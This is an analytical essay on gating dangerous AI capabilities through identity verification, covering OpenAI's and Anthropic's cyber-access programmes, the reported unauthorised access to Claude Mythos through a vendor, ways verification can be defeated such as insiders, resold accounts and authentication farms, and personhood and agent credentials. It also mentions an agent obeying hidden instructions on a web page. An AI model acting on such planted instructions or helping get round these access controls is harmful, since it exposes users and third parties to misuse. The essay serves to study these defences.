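*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) begins with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system. A model can guess the user's purpose from the wording and the earlier conversation, but an adversary can fake both. An adversary can also split an openly harmful request into questions like this one, none of which looks alarming.

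Facts about a user are harder to fake when someone else has checked them. Wybitul proposes that experts sort a model's possible answers into categories and attach a check to each. In his example from pathogen biology, anyone can get basic knowledge, but protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and answers about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. When the model starts an answer in a restricted category, the system looks up the user's credentials. If the user lacks the required one, the system refuses and explains which check is missing. If the category is unclear, the system can finish the answer but review it before the user sees it.

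An identity check costs less than $2 per user. Wybitul values it mainly because it leaves a record for investigators and may deter people who would rather not give their name. He expects certificates to be more useful because they show that the holder can handle dangerous material responsibly.

Wybitul's strongest argument concerns requests that models already refuse. If a company offers verification only for those requests, legitimate users can't be worse off, since anyone who dislikes the check can accept the refusal as before. But adversaries might gain, because one who has a certificate can now get an answer that the model used to refuse everyone. Wybitul replies that companies can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries, but it is an open question whether real checks can do this.

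Requests that models currently answer are harder to handle, because a new check restricts access that legitimate users already have. To estimate the effect, Wybitul considers a badly calibrated system that demands verification for every question about pathogens. Using a dataset of a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude, sorted by topic, he added up the topics whose names contained fragments such as "virus", "genom" or "infect". These topics made up 0.85% of the conversations. He compares this with the roughly 0.5% of queries that he says Constitutional Classifiers wrongly refuse, a figure slightly higher than the one that system's developers measured.

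Wybitul treats 0.85% as an upper bound because a real system would restrict only some of these questions. His keywords also include "neuro" and "cell", which match many topics unrelated to pathogens. But the data excludes companies that use Claude through their own software, and a vaccine manufacturer probably asks about viruses more often than the average subscriber.

Checking a small share of conversations can also affect a large share of users. If the topics came up at random, 57% of users with 100 conversations each would be asked to verify at least once. In practice, the questions probably cluster among biologists, who could verify once and continue. People with a single question about a virus would have to verify just to get that answer, and many would give up.

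Wybitul admits several other limits. Some dangerous knowledge may be indispensable for harmless work, so experts couldn't restrict it without hindering legitimate users. The software that sorts answers will make mistakes. Linking real names to questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates could lose access altogether, so he suggests approving them manually in the meantime.

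### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's reasoning was much like Wybitul's, and it acknowledged that earlier restrictions had hindered honest work. Users could now get fewer refusals by verifying their identity. Willison (2026) explains that they did this with a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. Teams that needed still more permissive models could ask to join an invitation-only group. OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission.

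In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refuses fewer requests and can analyse compiled programs without their source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI wrote that it did not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves" and would rely on clear, objective criteria such as identity checks.

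OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) set out three levels of access and illustrated them with a known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites.

| Level | Intended users | Request to write an exploit for the flaw | Request to try it on a live website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | Refused, or offered a harmless scanner instead | Not shown |
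| GPT-5.5 with trusted access | Verified defenders | Wrote a working exploit | Refused, and offered to check systems the user owns |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Not shown | Built the attack and ran it on a local test copy |

The request in the last column names a website but includes no evidence that the user is authorised to attack it. At the highest access level, OpenAI relies on having approved the organisation and its intended use, and on monitoring what the organisation does. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than GPT-5.5 and didn't intend it to be much more capable, so the access restrictions controlled who could use a more permissive model.

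OpenAI also tightened its account rules. From 1 June, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on Advanced Account Security, which replaces passwords with sign-in methods that a fake login page can't steal. Organisations could instead confirm that their own sign-in systems offered similar protection. A later rule required individuals to have a hardware key, a small device that proves its holder is present. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gives the deadline as 1 September, while OpenAI's help page gives 1 October. Members who missed the deadline would return to standard access.

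An individual who applies now has to go through these steps:

1. Sign in to an adult's account with an eligible paid plan, and open the setup checklist.
2. Register at least two secure sign-in methods, including one physical hardware key.
3. Save the recovery keys and sign in again. Passwords, text-message codes and ordinary email recovery no longer work.
4. Verify their identity.
5. Choose which hardware key to use for the programme, and wait for a decision.

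Completing the steps doesn't guarantee approval. Approved users must still switch on the reduced refusals, and they may not resell or pass on their access.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers. According to The Stack, Daybreak Blue was for defensive work with general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red added specialised models for authorised attacks on systems under test. The most restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* presents the model as a major advance in finding and fixing flaws, so here the access checks protect a more capable model too. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first. They need separate approvals for Red and for the model, and must connect from approved network addresses.

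The gap between the tiers has since grown. The late-November version of OpenAI's help page lists reduced refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. Reduced refusals on the newer models require Red, which individuals can't apply for. A freelance security researcher who has passed every check must therefore choose between a newer model with ordinary refusals and an older one that refuses less.

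### Project Glasswing and Claude Mythos

Anthropic began with a much shorter list. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes Project Glasswing, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 along with the model Claude Mythos Preview. In tests, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and written working exploits for some of them. Anthropic engineers without security training could ask for an exploit in the evening and have one by the morning.

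Anthropic decided against a general release and instead gave access to 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to about 40 other organisations. It also provided $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It wanted defenders to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model.

In November, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Claude Mythos 5.2 is for organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research that apply for it. This is close to Wybitul's proposal, since a user's credentials determine which answers the same model will give. It also avoids training a separate model for each kind of user, which Wybitul thought impractical if there were dozens of kinds.

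Approved customers may not want an AI company to keep records of their unfixed flaws. With zero data retention, the company doesn't store a customer's requests and answers, so it has little to examine if it suspects misuse. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit access to its permissive models for customers with zero data retention. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system Anthropic introduced for businesses in September that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. OpenAI has a similar requirement for GPT-6 Cyber. Automated monitoring can flag a suspicious request as it happens, but an investigator tracing a slow intrusion may need records from weeks earlier.

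### How outsiders reached Mythos

Two weeks after Glasswing's launch, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. It relied on documents and one unnamed person familiar with the matter. The Next Web adds that the group collected information about unreleased models and gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

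Anthropic confirmed much less, saying it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning the systems of an outside company that works for it. It said it had no evidence that the access had reached its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. Anthropic didn't confirm who the users were, when they got in or what they did in this statement.

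According to Fortune (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, one member of the group worked for the contractor and had some legitimate access, and the group then guessed the model's web address from what it knew of Anthropic's naming habits. Some of that knowledge came from data that hackers had earlier taken from Mercor, a company that supplies AI training work. Fortune wrote on 23 April that the group reportedly still had access.

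If this account is right, the vendor's access controls failed, but the model's safeguards did not, and nobody deceived Anthropic when it chose the Glasswing organisations. Once the group knew the address, a worker with permission for one job could apparently reach and share a model meant for other people. The vendor's system should have checked whether that worker was entitled to use Mythos. A stricter identity check on the partners would have made no difference.

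Monitoring might have caught the group, but SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports the source's claim that its members weren't using the model for cybersecurity. A monitor that looks for attacks would probably ignore a request to build a website. The claim is convenient for the group, and the live demonstration can't confirm it, because it proves that they had access but not how they had used the model before.

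### Four ways verification can fail

An adversary can get past verification with a forged identity, such as a fake passport or an invented company. They can use a real identity by stealing someone's account or paying its owner for access. They can work through an insider at an approved organisation, who may be disloyal or just have a hacked laptop. Or they can apply under their own name, pass every check honestly and then do harm.

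The Mythos group depended on an insider, at least according to the press. Each of the measures that OpenAI and Anthropic use addresses some of these failures and leaves others untouched:

| Measure | Forged identity | Borrowed identity | Insider | Harmful aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID check (OpenAI, for individuals) | Catches some | Little effect after approval | No effect | Deters some |
| Review of organisations (both companies) | Catches some | Little effect after approval | No effect | Catches some |
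| Hardware key (OpenAI, for individuals) | No effect | Stops remote theft, but not lending | No effect | No effect |
| Approved network addresses (OpenAI, for GPT-6 Cyber) | No effect | Makes it harder | No effect from the office | No effect |
| Monitoring of use (both companies) | May catch misuse | May catch misuse | May catch misuse | May catch misuse |

Stronger sign-in methods mostly protect honest members from account theft. A member who wants to share access can plug in the key and let somebody else use the computer, or forward that person's requests. OpenAI forbids this, but the ban works only if the company notices violations, and the trade in resold Claude access suggests that people will break such rules for money.

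A well-funded adversary may not need to forge anything. A verification programme would have asked for proof from the group that posed as security staff in 2025. But a government that sponsors such a group can issue genuine passports, and it could set up a real security firm that does ordinary work for a year before applying. The check would then correctly confirm that the firm exists and employs the applicants.

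For people who pass verification with truthful information but intend harm, the model's remaining refusals matter more than any identity check. In May, OpenAI said it would still stop verified users of GPT-5.5 from stealing passwords, spreading malicious software or attacking other people's systems. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the scope that researchers set. This should prevent the model from entering the wrong network by accident, but a dishonest researcher can include a victim's network in the scope.

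The risk from insiders grows with the size of the programme. Suppose each person with access has a one in 10,000 chance of letting an outsider in during a year. The chance of at least one leak is then about 10% with 1,000 people and over 99% with 50,000. These numbers are illustrative, but a programme for thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams has to expect leaks and be ready to cut them off. Glasswing admitted only about 50 organisations and had a reported leak on its first day, which suggests that contractors should be counted too.

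Outsiders can't tell how often verification fails unless they know how many legitimate applicants a company rejects and how many approved users misuse their access. OpenAI's announcements from February to May give neither figure. Companies could estimate wrongful rejections by having a second team review a random sample of refused applications. Misuse is harder to count because companies are least likely to catch the most careful adversaries.

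In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) describes cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026 that involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The cases suggest that adversaries can do a lot with models that are easier to get. They don't show that the restrictions on Mythos worked, because the report presents only some of the cases Anthropic found and far fewer people had access to Mythos. Anthropic also argues that AI's ability to speed up and widen every stage of an attack is a bigger danger than its ability to write exploits. If so, restricting access to the best exploit-writing model leaves much of the problem unaddressed.

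### Legitimate users who can't get in

Every organisation outside Glasswing that would have used Mythos for honest defence was a false rejection, and there must have been thousands. Anthropic accepted this deliberately. OpenAI tried to avoid it, but its programme has become more selective since April. OpenAI now considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". An antivirus company can easily show this, but the only IT administrator at a small hospital probably can't, although the hospital may need the help more. The criterion also depends heavily on judgement, which is in tension with OpenAI's promise of clear and objective criteria.

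The security rules also exclude some honest people. A volunteer who maintains free software may not want to pay for a subscription and a hardware key, and a member who loses every key and recovery code may never get the account back. OpenAI has good reasons for these rules, since a stolen account with reduced refusals is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one.

Some Claude users say that Anthropic suspended them after they showed Russian or Chinese passports in an identity check. Under Anthropic's rules of November 2026, access depends on a customer's location and on who owns the customer's company. A passport is weak evidence of either, since a Russian engineer may have lived in Berlin for ten years and work for a German firm. If Anthropic suspended such a person because of the passport alone, it misapplied its own rules. The complaints don't show that this happened, because suspended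 users see only the outcome, and a network address or a payment card could also have played a part.

Mistakes like this will never affect most applicants from countries the company serves, but they could affect almost everyone with the wrong document. Wybitul's suggestion of manual approval would help if applicants could show a residence permit or a letter from an employer.

### Does a head start help if access leaks?

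Advocates of restricted access can concede all these failures and still argue that it gives software companies time to fix flaws before attackers can find them. Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and the companies that make the software fix 100 a month. If attackers get an equally good model after eight months, 200 flaws remain, compared with 800 if they get it after two months. If the developer had released the model to everyone on the first day, attackers could have searched for all 1,000.

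A leak during those months does less damage than a general release, because one group can attack only a limited number of targets. The Next Web judges that the Mythos incident undermined the logic of a head start "without entirely defeating it", which seems fair. The group was using a model on someone else's computers, and the company that controls those computers can cut off the group's access. If the group had stolen the weights, the files that make up the model, it could have run Mythos on its own machines and given copies to anyone.

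The head start works best for widely used software. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, hundreds of millions of people benefit without access to the model, so a short list of partners can protect many outsiders. The head start does much less for a company whose vulnerabilities are in software it wrote itself or servers it misconfigured. Someone has to examine that company's systems to find those flaws, which is a good argument for OpenAI's broader programme.

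People also have to install the fixes. Attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw, and in OpenAI's demonstration, GPT-5.5 turned public descriptions of the React flaw into a working exploit. Once attackers have a model that can do this and rarely refuses, a hospital that takes three months to install updates is in more danger after the fix appears than before. The head start has to be long enough for people to install fixes as well as find flaws, and the developer has little control over how long it lasts.

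Open-weight models are the main threat to verified access. In February, OpenAI said it expected many models with strong cybersecurity skills, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon, and cited this as a reason to give defenders access to its own models first. The open-weight models in the CyberDualEval tests refused almost no requests, and developers cannot withdraw such models once they are released or verify their users' identities.

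This weakens the case for restricting a model like GPT-5.5-Cyber, which differed from its public version mainly in which requests it refused, because adversaries can already use an open-weight model that won't refuse them. The case is stronger for Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Cyber as long as they can find flaws that open-weight models miss. A developer could test this regularly by running the best open-weight model on the same software as the restricted model and counting how many of the same flaws it finds. Once it finds nearly all of them, the restriction does little to hinder attackers but still prevents defenders who can't get verified from using the better tool.

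## Credentials for persons and for AI agents

A company that gives people access to a powerful hacking model has good reason to ask for a passport. A free email service or discussion forum usually doesn't, and some of its users would leave rather than show one. It still wants to stop one spammer from opening ten thousand accounts, but tests of ability no longer do that reliably. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, suggest that people prove they are real people with a credential that reveals nothing else about them. Their proposal assumes AI systems can't pass as a person offline or break modern cryptography.

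The proposal requires that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that nobody be able to link a person's uses of it on different websites, even if the issuer and the websites pool their records. The issuer could be a government, a company or a non-profit organisation. To find out whether an applicant already has a credential, it can check an identity document, scan part of the body, or rely on existing members to vouch for newcomers. The limit is hard to enforce through vouching, because someone with two separate circles of friends may get two credentials.

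Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that nobody has to trust a particular one. A forum that accepts credentials from three issuers may therefore get up to three accounts per person. This weakens the limit on accounts, but a spammer with three accounts is a much smaller problem than one with ten thousand.

### Getting a credential and showing it

Suppose a state offers a credential to everyone who has a tax number. One way to do it would be:

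1. The applicant proves that the tax number is theirs, and the state checks that nobody has used it to get a credential before.
2. The applicant's phone creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key. The state adds the public key to a list of valid credentials and marks the tax number as used, without recording which key belongs to which number.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone computes another number, called a nullifier, from the private key and the forum's name.
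4. The phone sends the forum the nullifier, with a proof that it comes from a private key matching some public key on the list.
5. The forum checks the proof and opens an account if it hasn't seen the nullifier before.

The proof must not reveal which key on the list is the person's, or websites could use the key to track them. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. For example, a colour-blind woman might doubt that a red ball and a green ball differ. She shows them to a friend, puts them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. A friend who sees the colours is always right, while one who guesses has about a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After twenty correct answers, she is convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which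 is red.

The nullifier enforces the limit. The same key always gives the same nullifier for the same forum, so the forum will detect a second sign-up. The key gives an unrelated nullifier for another website, and neither site can work out the key. If the forum bans someone, it can block their nullifier without learning their name.

This works only while the person keeps the same key. Someone who reports a lost phone and gets a new credential also gets new nullifiers, so a banned spammer could return. Adler and colleagues recognise that easy replacement makes the limit harder to enforce. An issuer could slow down replacement, but that would lock out honest people who lose their phones for longer.

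### World ID

World, formerly called Worldcoin, was already the largest system of this kind in 2024. Sam Altman co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity, and also runs OpenAI, where Adler, Hitzig and one of their colleagues worked. Their paper says it doesn't endorse World ID.

To get a verified World ID, a person looks into the Orb, a white sphere that photographs the face and irises. Fortune (2026) describes the result as a 12,800-digit "iris code". According to World, as quoted in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb checks that the person hasn't verified before, sends the encrypted images to their phone and deletes its own copies.

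Checking that someone is new gets harder as more people join, because there are more codes that theirs could match by accident. Suppose the codes of two different people match once in 1.8 billion comparisons. With 18 million people enrolled, about 1% of newcomers would be falsely rejected. With a billion enrolled, the number World has aimed for, 43% would be. World could require a closer match before rejecting anyone, but more people might then enrol twice. These figures are illustrative, and World's real error rate may be much lower.

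Many people with a World account have never had their eyes scanned by an Orb. Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs* reported in April 2025 that only 12.35 million of about 26 million World IDs were verified. Eightco (2025), an investment company that buys World's cryptocurrency, reported over 17 million verified people that October. World's own figure for April 2026 was 17.9 million, with roughly 1.1 million in North America, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026). Eightco (2026) reported that by July over 18 million of World's more than 39 million members were verified.

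All these totals ultimately come from World or its investors. If they are accurate, enrolment has slowed from nearly five million new people in five months to about one million in the next ten. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* reports that Tools for Humanity laid off staff in June 2026 and plans to focus on five countries and charge apps that check World IDs. The article also mentions 450 million users, but that must be the number of times people have used a World ID. Eightco puts that number at 475 million, or about 26 uses per verified person in three years. The total doesn't show how many of these checks were requested by outside websites.

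World now sells its checks to employers too. *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes a version for Zoom meetings that became generally available in October. It compares the Orb's picture of a person with a new selfie and with frames from the video call, and adds a "Human" badge to their video if all three match. World named several financial firms as partners but no bank as a customer. Two of the partners, Pantera Capital and the crypto arm of Bain Capital, have also bought World's cryptocurrency, so their participation is weak evidence of wider demand.

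### What the credential leaves open

A valid World ID shows that an Orb once scanned a person it hadn't recognised from an earlier scan, but not who is using the ID now. In the Zoom version, one check keeps the badge on an account for 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. Someone else using the account during that time might well appear with the badge.

The credential also doesn't show whether its holder is typing or has handed the account to an AI agent. It doesn't show what the holder intends either, since a swindler can pass an iris scan as easily as anyone else.

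A credential issued after a scan may not show that the scanned person ever had it. In 2023, according to The Block, Worldcoin admitted to "a few hundred instances" in which people had received an incentive to sign up and their new IDs had gone to somebody else's app. The company changed the in-person process and replaced its fixed QR codes with changing ones.

In April 2026, the crypto investigator ZachXBT made a larger allegation, warning of a black market in verified accounts, according to *Sam Altman's Crypto Project Worldcoin In Hot Water* (Basu, 2026). CoinGape describes a screenshot with prices as low as $0.50, but the screenshot doesn't prove that anyone completed a sale.

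If the price is real, a spammer could buy ten thousand accounts for $5,000, provided that many were for sale. Solving ten thousand CAPTCHAs costs about $20, so the credential would still make spam much more expensive, but an adversary who needs only one account would hardly notice the extra fifty cents.

Adler and colleagues expect the one-per-person limit to push up the price of credentials, because a seller gives up their only credential from that issuer. But someone who agreed to a scan in exchange for cryptocurrency and never visits a website that requests World ID loses very little by selling. The price might rise if more websites requested it.

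World can also ask for a new selfie and compare it with the Orb's picture stored on the phone. This should stop a buyer who has only the account, but not one who pays the original holder to take selfies on demand. Adler and colleagues call a business that pays people to do this an "authentication farm" and compare it to paid CAPTCHA solving. They suggest limiting how many accounts one credential can open and making credentials expire quickly. Both measures would make a large operation more expensive.

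### Tokens from devices

A website can also accept evidence about a visitor's device, which doesn't require an eye scan. Cloudflare began supporting an early system, Privacy Pass, in 2017. A visitor who solved one CAPTCHA received a batch of tokens to use later instead of solving more. This especially helped users of the anonymity network Tor, who often encountered CAPTCHAs.

If the issuer could recognise its tokens later, it could follow visitors from site to site. One way to prevent this is a blind signature, which David Chaum invented in the 1980s. The issuer signs a token without seeing its contents, much as someone could sign the outside of a sealed envelope and have carbon paper inside copy the signature onto the document.

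In the version based on RSA, a widely used form of cryptography, the issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It chooses them so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, and keeping only the remainder after dividing by N, gives back the original number. The visitor's device picks a token m and a random number r, and sends the issuer m × rᵉ. The issuer raises this to the power d and returns the result, mᵈ × r. The device divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on a token the issuer has never seen.

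As an example with small numbers, suppose N is 33, e is 3 and d is 7. If the token is 4 and the random number is 2, the device sends 4 × 2³ = 32. The issuer computes 32⁷, divides it by 33 and sends back the remainder, which is also 32. The device divides that by the random number to get the signature, 16. Any website can check the signature, because 16³ = 4,096 leaves a remainder of 4, the token, when divided by 33. The issuer saw only 32, which could have come from many tokens. In practice, N has more than 600 digits.

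In 2022, Apple added a system of this kind, called Private Access Tokens, to iPhones and Macs. Apple checks that a request comes from a genuine device with an account in good standing, and another company, such as Cloudflare or Fastly, signs the token, all without any action by the user. Apple doesn't learn which website the person is visiting, and the website doesn't learn which device the request came from.

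Getting a device token is far more convenient than a trip to an Orb, but tokens don't show that two visitors are different people, since someone with twenty phones can get tokens on all of them. Adler and colleagues make the same point about phone numbers and hardware keys, which aren't scarce enough to be used to count people. A token also verifies the device, not its operator, so an agent using a real Mac could probably benefit from one too.

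### Who answers for an agent?

Checking whether a visitor is a person is becoming less useful for many websites. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, reports Cloudflare's finding that bots made 57.5% of web page requests in June 2026. The French company Thales puts the share at 53%, and there is no standard way to measure it. Some of these bots shop or make bookings for customers. A shop that turns them away loses the sale, so it mainly needs to know who will pay and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

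Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare proposed in 2025, helps sites verify which developer an agent's requests come from. The developer publishes a public key on its own website, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature. The signature covers the name of the site the agent is visiting and an expiry time, so a copied signature won't work on another site or after it expires. OpenAI adopted this method for ChatGPT's agent in 2025, and Amazon's cloud service added it for agents that its customers run.

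The signature identifies the developer, but thousands of users may share one developer's agent. If one of them commits fraud, a shop that blocks the developer's key blocks every other user too. To treat users separately, the shop needs evidence of who sent the agent and what that person allowed it to do.

Many websites already do something similar with OAuth, the system behind "Sign in with Google" buttons. A traveller could log in to an airline's site and approve an agent to view bookings but not to buy tickets. The airline would give the agent a token with only that permission, and the traveller could cancel the token at any time. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) cites a draft extension of OAuth for agents that act on a user's behalf.

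Other proposals give agents credentials they can carry between services. *AI Identity* (2026) surveys several, including one for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software. It concludes that none of them can show whether an agent's reasoning is genuine or manipulated. For example, an agent with permission to buy tickets might follow hidden instructions on a web page and buy one for a stranger, and its signature and permission would still be valid.

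Counting agents is also harder than counting people. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out that an operator can copy an agent at almost no cost, so allowing one account per agent doesn't limit how many accounts the operator can have. A website can instead count the people behind the agents. World introduced AgentKit for this purpose in March 2026. It lets a verified person delegate their World ID to an agent, according to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*. Unchained describes a later version that works with agents such as Claude Code and Codex. If a ticket shop allows four tickets per person, a tout with a thousand agents linked to one World ID should still get only four.

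This lets a website hold someone responsible only in a limited way. A site can suspend the person behind a harmful agent without knowing their name, but Adler and colleagues note that a victim can't sue someone they can't identify. Suspension may deter a ticket tout, but probably not someone who expects to steal thousands of dollars.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through a new kind of legal entity. A bank could then trace an agent's owner by looking up the agent's credential in a public registry, much as it looks up a company today. The registry would have to be built first, and owners would lose the anonymity that personhood credentials are meant to protect.

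### Why a dishonest agent can stay silent

Nothing forces an agent to identify itself, but Adler and colleagues argue that voluntary disclosure can still help. They use a standard result from economics, which is that if everyone with a good record can easily prove it, they will, and people will be suspicious of those who don't.

This works better among visitors who admit to being agents than on the open web, where an adversary's agent can pass for an ordinary person. Suppose a website gets 500,000 visits from people, 490,000 from honest agents and 10,000 from adversaries' agents. The adversaries never identify themselves, and the website considers blocking every visitor who doesn't.

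| Who identifies themselves | Unidentified visits | Share from adversaries | Legitimate visits blocked per adversary's visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000,000 | 1% | 99 |
| All honest agents | 510,000 | 2% | 50 |
| All honest agents and 90% of people | 60,000 | 17% | 5 |

Even if every honest agent signs its requests, the lack of a credential is only weak evidence against a visitor, because most visitors without one are people. Lacking a credential becomes more suspicious once most people also carry one, but blocking visitors without credentials then also blocks the 50,000 visits from people who don't have one. Adversaries would also have a stronger reason to rent credentials.

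Honest agents may not sign either, since many sites block every agent they recognise. A developer has more reason to sign if websites offer something in return, such as higher rate limits or access to checkout pages. The share of agents that sign is hard to estimate. As Osmonbekov explains, detection systems can measure only traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern, so nobody can count all the agents that don't sign.

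### Objections to the credentials

The people without a credential would often be those who already have trouble proving who they are. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. They suggest offering several kinds of credential and asking for one only for extra features, so that basic services stay open to everyone. Biometrics could reach people without papers, since nearly everybody has irises or fingerprints, but so far only where there are scanners. World's app is available in more than 150 countries, according to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), but users still need to visit an Orb, its iris scanner, to prove they are human.

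Privacy critics have a strong case against the enrolment process. Zero-knowledge proofs protect people when they use a credential, but the issuer has to examine each person first, and nobody can replace an iris after a leak. INSS, a US defence research institute, warns that the Orb could become a serious vulnerability in the hands of an adversary. World's chief product officer told Fortune that people don't have to hand over their photos to anyone at the company, and pointed to its open-source code. That reasonably answers worries about storage, but not whether the scan was justified. Torpey reports that Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in May 2024 because it considered the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive".

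Courts and regulators have also questioned whether people consented freely. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the project to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had induced people to consent by offering cryptocurrency. The Philippine privacy regulator issued a cease-and-desist order that October for a similar reason. EPIC, a US privacy group, sees the payments as part of a growing market in personal data. Paying people less would reduce this pressure, but World's new customers may create another kind, because employees may find it hard to refuse when their company installs an Orb in the office.

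The best defence of personhood credentials is Adler and colleagues' argument that, without them, websites overwhelmed by AI agents may demand government ID, which would link people's legal names to everything they do online. This is plausible, but a website could demand both the credential and the ID. Once a credential becomes common, refusing to show it may look suspicious, even to sites that managed without it before.

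Issuers would also have a lot of power. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and a dishonest issuer could add keys for people who don't exist. Websites would have trouble noticing the fake keys, because the proofs hide which key each visitor is using. Adler and colleagues recommend outside audits and competing issuers. Device tokens have a similar problem, since Apple decides which devices count as genuine. Agent signing is more open, because any developer can publish a key, but a small developer's key isn't much use if the large bot-protection companies don't recognise it.

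Coercion is the hardest of these problems. A violent partner or a gang can take someone's phone and make them pose for every selfie. Short expiry dates limit how long a stolen credential works, but they don't help much if the thief can force the owner to renew it. The privacy rules also make this abuse harder to notice. Anthropic found networks of fraudulent accounts by looking for links between them, but the issuer of a personhood credential isn't supposed to see that someone has suddenly started using the credential on a hundred websites.
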